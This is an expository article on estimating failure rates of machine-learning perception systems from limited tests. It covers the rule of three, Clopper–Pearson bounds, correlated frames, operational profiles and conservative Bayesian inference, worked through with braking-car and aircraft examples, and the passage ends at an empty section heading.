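# Statistical safety assessment of machine-learning perception with limited testing data

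## Perception failures and why testing runs short

Statistical safety assessment of machine-learning perception estimates, from a limited number of tests, how often a system that senses its surroundings through a trained model will fail in a way that can cause harm. Perception means turning raw sensor signals, such as camera images, into information that the rest of the system can act on, for example that an obstacle stands 40 metres ahead. Self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones often use neural networks for this. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many parameters, which an optimisation procedure sets by fitting them to labelled examples. Even good networks make mistakes. An assessor has to estimate how often, but when the rate is as low as safety requires, measuring it directly usually takes more tests than anyone can run.

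### A car approaching an obstacle

A car driving towards a stationary obstacle is about the simplest case in which a perception error can kill someone. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin et al., 2021) analyses a version in which a neural network called YOLO looks for the obstacle in each camera image. Single outputs are noisy, so a filter passes a detection to the controller only if YOLO detected the obstacle in at least two of the last three images. The controller then applies no braking, light braking or full braking, depending on the car's speed and distance from the obstacle. If it receives no detection, it does not brake. The car must stop more than five metres from the obstacle.

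Missing an obstacle in one image usually does no harm, because the next image arrives a moment later. A run of misses is dangerous because it can delay braking until the car can no longer stop in time. YOLO is more likely to detect an obstacle as the car gets closer, and its successive outputs are correlated because the weather and viewpoint hardly change from one image to the next. Cleaveland and colleagues build both observations into their model.

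The correlation between misses strongly affects how much the filter helps, even when the network's error rate on single images stays the same. Suppose the network misses the obstacle in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, two or more out of three images would go wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the filter would remove most of the errors. If the misses always came together, the filter would fail 10% of the time, which is no better than using a single image.

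### Why the failure rate has to be measured

An engineer can correct an error in a conventional program by finding the faulty line, but a learned detector has no such line. Wiesbrock (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that nobody knows what the individual parameters mean, so nobody can find the point at which the network went wrong. Training makes the network right on as many examples as possible but leaves some wrong. Further testing can always turn up another failure, so a single failed test is little evidence of the detector's quality, which depends on how many failures there are.

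A survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describes other difficulties with a purely analytical argument. Nobody has written an exact specification of what an obstacle looks like in pixels, and there are far too many possible images to check them all. A network's confidence score does not solve the problem either, because the network can be wrong with high confidence. For a factory robot with a laser scanner, an engineer can define the safety requirement almost directly in terms of the sensor signal, by comparing the braking distance with the measured distance to the nearest object. A car that must treat a pedestrian differently from a moving vehicle needs more information than the laser provides, so it needs a learned component.

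Wiesbrock concludes that only statistics can establish functional quality. That is right about the failure rate, but knowledge of the design still has some use. An engineer who knows how a camera works has good reason to expect more misses in fog than in clear air, even without knowing how many more.

### The basic terms

The *failure probability* is the chance that a defined failure occurs in one test unit. For the braking car, the natural unit is the *encounter*, one complete approach to an obstacle, and the failure might be a collision. A *condition* is a measurable circumstance of the encounter, such as speed, visibility or light. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A manufacturer might restrict it to daylight and dry roads, in which case the car is not required to perform well at night.

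The *operational profile* describes how often each condition occurs in actual use. Two competent testers who ignore it can get very different results for the same system. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures measures 86%. The correct figure for Germany, which has about four cats to every three dogs, is 90.7%.

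Averaging over the profile can hide conditions in which the system fails much more often. Suppose the braking car fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters in dry weather and in 20 of every 1,000 in heavy rain, and that heavy rain accounts for 5% of encounters. The overall failure probability is then about 2 in 1,000, a tenth of the probability in heavy rain. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object for this reason to models with one global failure probability, and they keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions. Each combination then needs its own data, and three yes-or-no conditions already make eight combinations.

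An assessor can observe test results but not the failure probability itself. An *upper confidence bound* is a value calculated from those results by a procedure designed so that, if the testing were repeated, the bound would fall below the true failure probability in at most a stated share of repetitions, here 5%. The 5% describes the procedure, not any single bound. As Kalra and Paddock (2016) explain in *Driving to safety*, once the data are in, the computed range either contains the true rate or does not. A *conservative estimate* does not understate the failure probability, so a 95% upper bound is conservative in at least 95% of repetitions if its assumptions hold.

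### The zero-failure rule

The easiest bound to compute is also the most favourable one, for a test series with no failures. Let p be the true failure probability per encounter. One encounter passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent encounters all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean series becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean series would still happen 5% of the time:

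(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure probability were higher than this, the tester would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Medical researchers also use it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest, and warns against taking such a result as proof that a treatment is harmless.

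Solving for n gives the number of tests to plan for, but a single failure raises that number. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010), a report on testing nuclear weapons, gives the general binomial rule for calculating the bound when failures occur. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no more failures than occurred equals 5%.

| 95% upper bound on the failure probability | Encounters needed with no failure | Encounters needed with one failure |
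|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Tightening the bound tenfold requires ten times as many tests, and one failure raises the required number by nearly 60%. Each further failure raises it again. For a looser target, a 5% bound at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) lists 45 tests with no failures, and 77, 105 and 132 tests with one, two and three failures.

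The tester has to choose the row and column before testing starts. If a tester plans for 299 encounters without a failure, sees one failure, and then continues to 473 in the hope of seeing no more, the car gets two chances to pass. A car with a true failure probability of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

A car that meets the target can also fail the test. If the target is 0.1% and the car's true failure probability is 0.01%, the car still has about a one-in-four chance of at least one failure in 2,995 encounters. A manufacturer therefore needs either a failure probability well below the target or a budget for more tests than the middle column of the table shows.

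All of this assumes that the tests are independent, but frames from one camera or LiDAR (laser ranging) recording are not. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) asked whether public driving data could show that a LiDAR detector's rate of wrong detections stays below 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The validation part of nuScenes, one of their two datasets, has 6,019 frames. By the rule of three, 6,019 independent tests with no errors would give an upper bound of about 0.05%. But the frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and neighbouring frames show the same objects from almost the same place. If each scene counts as one test, no errors in 150 tests gives a bound of about 2%. Patel and Jung found that neither dataset had enough independent recordings to verify any of the three limits.

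### Miles and hours

The best-known application of the zero-failure rule concerns whole vehicles on public roads. In 2013, crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

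That figure assumes no one dies. The same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, to estimate a fatality rate this low to within 20%. It would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test would detect the difference. Less severe events are much easier to measure because they happen more often. For reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety", at least for deaths and injuries, and that other methods would have to supplement road testing.

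Aviation faced the same problem earlier, with stricter targets. Engineers traditionally required systems such as flight controls to have failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that a system meeting the 10⁻⁹ target on ten-hour missions would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years. Faster computers shorten the wait for some kinds of software, but they don't reduce the number of runs needed. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), establishing a one-in-a-billion bound by sampling alone takes roughly three billion runs without a failure.

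### Replacing tests with assumptions

These calculations treat the system as a black box, known only by its test record. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list, in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025), argues that this is unrealistic. Nobody develops a vehicle without taking many precautions, the contributor says, so there is always some confidence in its safety before the first mile, and the useful question is how much the driving adds. This is a fair objection, but the assessor must still justify the earlier confidence. Most of the alternatives developed since place a similar burden on the assessor. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they typically depend on fully specified prior beliefs, detailed operational data or validated simulation models.

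An assumption can take the place of an enormous number of tests even if it is false. Butler and Finelli examined a popular proposal to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion, so a target that was out of reach of testing looks achievable. Without independence, the same data are compatible with a system failure probability as high as 1% per hour at one execution per second. Testing could not establish whether failures are independent at these rates. In one of their scenarios, testers could run the system for a hundred years without seeing a joint failure and still misjudge its reliability by a factor of several hundred. Knight and Leveson ran an experiment with 27 versions of one program, in which joint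 failures were frequent enough to observe, and found them much more common than independence would predict.

Monotonicity is the more modest assumption that the failure probability does not fall as conditions move in the direction ranked as harder. Suppose that the braking car has to work in dense fog, light mist and clear air, and that the assessor wants a 1% bound for each. Testing each condition separately takes 299 failure-free encounters per condition, or 897 in all. If the assessor assumes that the car is at least as safe in mist and clear air as in fog, 299 failure-free encounters in dense fog establish the 1% bound for all three, saving 598 encounters. The assumption does not tighten the bound, so a 0.1% bound in fog still takes 2,995 failure-free encounters in fog.

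The assumption can also be wrong. On a clear evening, a low sun may dazzle the camera in a way it never would through fog, and then the fog tests are not a reliable guide to performance that evening. Cleaveland and colleagues apply the same idea to the car's position, on the intuition that being farther from an obstacle is generally safer. They acknowledge rare exceptions here too, when being slightly closer is safer because the detector works better there.

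## Deciding what counts as a failure and what the test data represent

A failure bound applies only to the failure the assessor defined and the conditions the tests sampled. The assessor has to settle both before testing starts. The same recordings of the braking car could give a failure rate of 10% if the assessor counts images with a missed obstacle, but 0.1% if the assessor counts approaches that end in a collision.

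### From a wrong output to a harmful event

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, separates three levels of failure, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft comes close to a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. An *incorrect response* is a miss in a single image. A *malfunction* of the component is a failure to confirm the sign from the set of 12. A *failure condition* is an effect on the aircraft as a whole, here a missing alert, which can also result from other faults, such as broken hardware. A missing alert may not lead to an accident, because the pilots are also supposed to look out for the signs.

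Pai defines the network's failure probability as the combined probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so the randomness comes from which images the aircraft encounters.

Some wrong outputs matter more than others. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) consider a car that has to halt at stop signs and count only missed signs as safety-related failures. They count a safety violation only if the component also gives no warning that its output may be wrong. This keeps the target simple, but false alarms need their own limit because a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. Pai also leaves out false alarms and acknowledges that this makes the resulting requirements too optimistic.

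For the braking car, a miss in one image is a wrong output, a collision is the harmful event, and a dangerous run of misses lies between them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) call this a *hazardous misperception pattern*, meaning a driving situation together with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. The definition has to include the situation because fewer misses are enough to cause a crash at higher speed.

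### Deriving a perception requirement

Safety targets usually limit harm per hour or per kilometre, but engineers building a detector need a limit on its errors. Salay and colleagues connect the two by writing the crash probability for each hazard as a product of three factors: how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the detector then makes a dangerous run of errors, and how often such a run ends in a crash.

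Suppose the braking car is allowed to hit a stationary obstacle at most once in 10 million kilometres, and it encounters one every 1,000 kilometres. It may then collide in at most 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If the assessor assumes that every dangerous run of misses ends in a crash, such runs may also occur in at most 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If simulations show that only one such run in five ends in a crash, the limit on runs rises to 5 in 10,000. A real car faces many hazards, and the crash limits for each, plus an allowance for unlisted hazards, must not add up to more than the overall target.

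Pai carries the derivation down to the single image. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure condition, such as a missing alert in this system, once per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to allot 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs. It then halved this to 2 in 10,000, because an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average. The system fails to confirm a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and misses are independent, the probability of this is

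Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed over i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images contain the misses. The result equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings the result down to about 5 in 100,000.

This calculation, like the braking car's filter, depends on misses being independent. If misses always occurred together, a network that met the requirement of 0.1 could still fail to confirm the sign in 10% of approaches, 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai agrees that successive images are correlated, but replies that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which testers must then verify on correlated data. That reply is adequate only if testers check the per-approach limit directly, because a network can meet the single-image requirement and still exceed that limit. Under the zero-failure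 rule, this check takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign.

### Searching for acceptable performance in a simulator

A short formula is enough when an alert depends only on a count of detections. When perception, control and motion all affect each other, engineers can use a simulator. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, start by describing the perception system with a few numbers, called its *performance characteristics*. In their introductory example, a controller has to keep a pendulum upright using camera-based estimates of its angle and angular velocity. The characteristics are the standard deviations of the errors in these two estimates.

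The simulator takes a pair of these values, runs one episode from a random starting position, and records whether the pendulum stayed within 45 degrees of vertical. The designer chooses a failure threshold, here 10%, and the acceptable set is every pair whose failure probability is below it. Katz and colleagues first mapped this set by brute force. They simulated 10,000 episodes at each of the 441 points on a 21-by-21 grid of possible pairs, or 4.41 million episodes in total.

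Katz and colleagues' faster method chooses which point to simulate next after every episode. It counts the successes and failures at each point and converts the counts into a probability distribution over the point's failure probability. Once at least 95% of that distribution lies below the threshold, the point enters the acceptable set and is not simulated again. The remaining episodes go mostly to points that seem likely to qualify or that have had little testing. The method also uses the counts from neighbouring points in each point's estimate, giving closer neighbours more weight, and Katz and colleagues call the result *smoothing bandits*. In the full version, the algorithm estimates from the data how far this sharing should extend around each point, so that it extends less far where the failure probability changes quickly.

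With a fixed reach, the method found most of the acceptable set after 500 episodes, about 0.01% as many as brute force. After 2,000 episodes, it had wrongly accepted two points. A version without borrowing needed about 5,000 episodes to find most of the set and wrongly accepted one point.

The main experiment used a camera system that helps an aircraft avoid other aircraft. Two characteristics described how the detection probability falls with distance, and a third was the camera's horizontal field of view. The brute-force map used 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations of these characteristics. The threshold for an acceptable combination was a 30% chance of a near mid-air collision. In five trials on each problem, smoothing bandits with the estimated reach needed the fewest simulations, and at least 95% of the points they accepted were truly acceptable.

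Most of the saving comes from borrowing results across similar detectors. The 500 episodes average little more than one for each of the 441 points, whereas a pendulum point judged only on its own results would need 28 episodes without a failure. The saving therefore depends on the assumption that similar detectors have similar failure probabilities. The thresholds of 10% and 30% are also far too loose for a road vehicle. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a point judged alone would need about 30,000 failure-free episodes, and the experiments do not test how much borrowing would reduce that number. These savings are all in simulated episodes, so an engineer still needs real test data to show that a real detector has the required characteristics.

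### Counting encounters instead of frames

None of the three aircraft characteristics measures how long a run of misses lasts, which can matter more than the number of misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car following another vehicle. The car's chance of avoiding a collision depended much more on the length of the gaps between detections than on the overall detection rate. Even a detector with a low detection rate could be safe if its gaps were short enough. An assessor who counts whole encounters accounts for gap length automatically, because each encounter includes the gaps and the braking that followed.

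Counting frames also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because frames from the same encounter are not independent. Suppose the tester records 100 encounters of 50 frames each. The more strongly the results within an encounter are correlated, the fewer independent tests the 5,000 frames amount to.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent frames that would estimate the miss rate equally precisely. Let n be the total number of frames, m the number per encounter, and ρ the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always identical. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short derivation. The variance of the number of misses in an encounter is the sum of the m variances of the single frames and the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Each covariance is ρ times the variance of a single frame, so the total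 is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what independent frames would give. The effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ between frames | Factor 1 + 49ρ | Effective sample size of 5,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 1,449 |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 463 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 196 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the apparent evidence, and testers can easily measure the wrong correlation. Noonan (2026) shows in *The Exceedance Design Effect* that when results are judged against a cutoff, ρ must be the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes, which can be very different from the correlation between the underlying scores. In a reading test for a language model, the scores for questions about the same paragraph had a correlation of about −0.003. After Noonan split the scores at the 90th percentile, the correlation was 0.064. In the braking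 example, a correlation of 0.064 would reduce 5,000 frames to the equivalent of about 1,200 independent ones, but a tester who looked only at the detector's confidence scores might have found nothing to correct.

Encounters of unequal length reduce the effective sample size further, because long encounters contribute more correlated pairs. Noonan replaces m by the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. If half of the 100 encounters have 20 frames and half have 80, the average is still 50 but the corrected m is 68, and at ρ = 0.2 the effective sample size falls from 463 to 347. The correction assumes that length is unrelated to the miss rate, which is doubtful for a car because slow approaches produce more frames and are probably easier.

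An effective sample size is an approximation that matches the variance of the estimate, and Noonan warns against treating it as an exact replacement for the sample size in a guarantee. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated classifiers tested on several texts per author. Confidence intervals calculated by formula were accurate only if they both corrected the sample size and allowed for the small number of authors. When a test series has no failures, the tester cannot even estimate ρ from it, because every outcome is the same.

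Counting encounters instead of frames avoids the problem. A hundred encounters without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3% per encounter. Treating the 5,000 frames as independent would give a bound fifty times smaller, 0.06%, but for failures per frame, when the event that matters is a failure in an encounter. Encounters can also be correlated, for example if they share a day's weather. If the tester drove 10 encounters on each of 10 days and the outcomes within a day had a correlation of 0.1, the 100 encounters would provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

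### Estimating the operational profile

Independent encounters are still misleading if they come from the wrong mix of conditions. The most direct way to estimate the operational profile is to record what the system, or a similar product, encounters in ordinary use. As Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, these recordings need no labels, so they cost less than test data. Public statistics are enough for some conditions. Salay and colleagues suggest using weather bureau data for rain and visibility, and vehicle sales data for the colours and shapes of other cars.

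Counting works for a few named conditions but not for images, which differ in too many ways. Dong and colleagues therefore used a second neural network to compress each image. For a simulated underwater vehicle, this reduced almost 200,000 pixel values to eight numbers. They then fitted a smooth probability distribution to the compressed images.

Training and test datasets rarely follow the operational profile. Developers usually balance them so that the network also performs well on rare categories. An assessor can correct for this by summing the failure rates for each group of inputs, weighted by the group's share in actual use. In an artificial two-dimensional problem, Dong and colleagues found an error rate of 0.30% when they weighted all regions of the input space equally, and 0.49% when they weighted them by the profile. The most common inputs in use lay near the boundary between the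 two classes, where the network made most of its mistakes. Reweighting cannot correct for conditions that the testers never sampled.

An error in the profile causes an error in the estimated failure probability. The braking car in the earlier example fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters in dry weather and in 20 of 1,000 in heavy rain. If heavy rain accounts for 15% of encounters instead of the assumed 5%, the overall failure probability is 3.85 in 1,000 instead of about 2. The error in the estimate equals the error in the share of heavy rain multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates, so the profile matters most for conditions in which the car performs much worse than usual.

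An assessor who is unsure what share of encounters occurs in each condition can use a range. If heavy rain accounts for 3% to 8% of encounters, dry weather accounts for at most 97%. Salay and colleagues would use the upper limit for both. With failure rates of 20 per 1,000 encounters in heavy rain and 1 per 1,000 in dry weather, this gives 0.08 × 20 + 0.97 × 1, or about 2.6 failures per 1,000. The estimate is conservative because the weights add up to more than 100%.

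Conditions also tend to occur together. Salay and colleagues note that rain is more likely when the road is slippery, which is when the car needs the longest distance to stop. If heavy rain accounts for half of the encounters on slippery roads, and the two failure rates stay the same, the car fails in 10.5 of every 1,000 encounters on those roads. An assessor who used the overall 5% share of rain would underestimate this failure rate by a factor of five.

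Some use will fall outside the operational design domain. Kläs and colleagues consider a sign detector intended for Germany that may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. They suppose that 0.05% of its use is outside Germany or involves redesigned signs, a share that can grow after deployment. Tests inside the domain give no information about these cases, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector fails in all of them. That leaves about 0.15% for failures inside the domain.

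### Label errors and reused test data

A tester can recognise a miss only if the obstacle is labelled. Annotators also make mistakes, often on the same images as the detector. If an annotator and the detector both miss a pedestrian in fog, the test records a correct result.

Kläs and colleagues account for wrong labels in the test data by assuming the worst, that every wrong label hides a failure. The true failure probability is then at most the bound from the test plus the share of wrong labels. In their example, a test on 100,000 images of stop signs has to show with 99.99% confidence that the detector's miss rate is at most 0.2%. With perfect labels, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, a rate they assume for illustration, it must miss fewer than 64.

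Further testing does not remove this term. If the braking car completes 3,000 encounters with no recorded failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the labels may be wrong in 0.1% of encounters, the bound rises to 0.2%, and more encounters with equally unreliable labels cannot bring it below 0.1%. At that point, money is better spent on checking labels than on more driving. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate from disagreements between several annotators, although this misses errors they all make.

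Kläs and colleagues also require test data that the developers did not use to train or optimise the model. Developers can break this rule without training on the test data, by choosing the version that scores best on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the detector, each with a true failure probability of exactly 1%, and tests them all on the same 299 encounters. Each version has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. If the versions' results were independent, the chance that at least one finished without a failure would be 64%. The team could then present that version with a 95% upper bound of 1% on its failure probability. In practice the versions would tend to fail in the same encounters, so the chance would lie between 5% and 64%.

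Testing the chosen version on 299 new encounters restores the original guarantee. If new encounters are too expensive, the team can divide the 5% error allowance among the 20 versions, which raises the requirement to 597 failure-free encounters on the shared test set. Dividing the allowance is valid only if the team fixed all 20 versions before seeing any results. If the team studies the failed encounters and retrains the detector on them, it may pass those encounters and still fail just as often on new ones.

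## Computing a failure bound from test results

Once an assessor has defined the failure and collected independent encounters, computing the bound is mostly arithmetic. The main choice is how much to assume before testing. The simplest method assumes only that the encounters are independent and share one failure probability. Bayesian methods also use prior beliefs about the system, and other methods split the results by condition.

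### The exact bound when there are failures

The general binomial rule behind the earlier table of test numbers is known as the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, after the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson, who published it in 1934. If the braking car's failure probability is p, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer in n encounters is

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i = 0 to k.

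The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. With no failures, this reduces to the zero-failure rule. With one or more failures, there is no short formula, but any statistics package can compute the bound.

| Failures in 10,000 encounters | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.078% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% |
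| 100 | 1.00% | 1.18% |

The bound is more than twice the observed failure rate with three failures, but only 18% above it with 100. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when failures are few. Because failures come in whole numbers, the method is conservative, and the bound usually falls below the true value in somewhat fewer than 5% of repetitions.

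Kläs and colleagues set a stricter standard in their stop-sign example. A test on 100,000 images must show with 99.99% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.2%. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.2% would miss 200 signs on average. To pass, a detector must miss so few signs that one with a 0.2% miss rate would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing as well. The chance that a detector with a 0.2% miss rate misses 149 signs or fewer is about 0.0095%, and the chance that it misses 150 or fewer is about 0.013%. The exact limit is therefore 149 misses, one more than Kläs and colleagues allow. At 95% confidence, the same test would allow 176 misses.

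If the detector sometimes warns that its output may be wrong, the same method can give a lower bound on the share of misses that come with a warning. Kläs and colleagues suppose that the detector misses 200 signs and gives a warning for 85 of them. With 99.99% confidence, it then warns in at least about 30% of its misses. After their allowance for use outside the operational design domain, this relaxes the limit on the miss rate from 0.15% to 0.21%. A detector with 200 misses would still fail, because the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.26%. The argument now relies on two bounds, each of which can be wrong, so the combined confidence is only 99.98%.

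### Adding a prior

A Bayesian assessor describes the unknown failure probability by a probability distribution. The *prior* is the distribution before testing, and the *posterior* is the distribution after the results have come in. For pass-or-fail tests the usual choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), because it is easy to update. After k failures in n encounters, the posterior is

Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

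The numbers a and b act like counts of earlier failures and successes, and the posterior mean is (a + k) / (a + b + n). The 95% bound is the value below which 95% of the posterior lies. Unlike a Clopper–Pearson bound, it gives a probability statement about this particular car's failure rate, but that statement is only as reliable as the prior.

When there are few failures, the prior can affect the bound more than the tests do. Suppose the braking car completes 299 encounters without a failure, for which the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1%. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure probabilities as equally likely and gives almost the same bound, 0.99%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for an assessor with no particular knowledge, gives 0.64%. An optimistic assessor who chose Beta(1, 3000) would have a bound of 0.1% before the first test and 0.09% after all 299. With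 100 failures in 10,000 encounters, the flat and Jeffreys priors give nearly the same bound, 1.18% and 1.17%.

Safety testing usually produces few failures or none. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor who has to supply a complete distribution will usually pick a mathematically convenient one. That choice adds assumptions the assessor has no evidence for, and with so few failures, the result can depend heavily on those assumptions.

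### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only the few prior beliefs that an assessor can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. Researchers first developed the method for failure-free tests of conventional systems, such as nuclear protection systems. Zhao and colleagues extend it to autonomous vehicles, which sometimes fail in testing.

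Their version starts from two beliefs. The first is that, with probability θ, the system meets an engineering goal ε, the failure probability its developers aimed for. The second is that the failure probability cannot be below some tiny floor, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst. The assessor wants to claim a bound p that is looser than ε.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on just two values. If the tests produce no failures, it puts weight θ on the goal itself and the rest just above the claimed bound. Among systems that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to pass every test. Among systems that violate the bound, one that only just violates it is the most likely to pass. The assessor's confidence in the bound after n failure-free tests is then

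θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the developers of the braking car aimed for 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |
| No prior, zero-failure rule | 2,995 |

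The method saves tests only if the prior confidence is above about 56%. The same pattern holds for fatalities. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to show that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. No amount of testing can establish a bound tighter than the goal, because neither belief rules out that the car only just meets it.

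A single failure can eliminate the reduction in testing that prior confidence allows. The floor has no effect on the result until a failure occurs. In the braking example with 90% prior confidence and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, one failure raises the total number of encounters needed from 830 to about 28,000. This is because, under the worst prior, a car that meets its goal is now almost perfect, so even one failure is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. If the assessor can justify a floor of one in a million, the total falls to about 7,700, which is still more than the 4,742 that the Clopper–Pearson bound requires.

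The method is also easy to misuse. The worst prior depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the expected failure rate can give a falsely favourable answer about a bound. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a similar mistake, which is to rely on one worst-case calculation when the assessor knows how many failures occurred but not which were misses and which were false alarms. In one of its examples, after a single failure, an assessor without this detail needed about a thousand times fewer further tests than one who had it. The assessor can avoid this mistake by repeating the calculation for every possible split between misses and false alarms and keeping the worst result.

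The same paper also shows that if the assessor has some doubt that the tests are independent, confidence first rises with the number of failure-free tests and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run without failures would also occur if the tests had been stuck in easy conditions.

### Evidence for the prior beliefs

The main objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that the prior beliefs need evidence of their own. In the last row of the table that has a prior, the assessor is already 95% sure that the car meets its goal and needs no tests, so the whole case rests on that belief. The calculation gives the most pessimistic answer consistent with the assessor's beliefs, but it cannot show whether those beliefs are correct.

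Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what share of them later turned out to be free of safety faults. This would require a lot of historical data. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of comparable systems meet their goal, an assessor would need 29 of them, all of which had met it. To show with the same confidence, by testing alone, that one system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, the assessor would need almost 30,000 encounters without a failure.

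Strong prior confidence is more plausible for a car with a simple backup, such as a separate emergency stop that uses no machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues expect their method to be most useful for such designs. A car that depends entirely on a learned detector has no comparable source of confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* recommends questioning experts through formal procedures and recalculating the result for every prior confidence that remains defensible. In the braking example, an assessor who could defend any prior confidence from 50% to 90% would have to plan for 3,270 encounters.

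Retraining the detector creates a further difficulty because test results support a claim only about the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old evidence still counts after an update. If the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor has only a weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, and no direct belief that it meets the goal.

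### Bounding each condition separately

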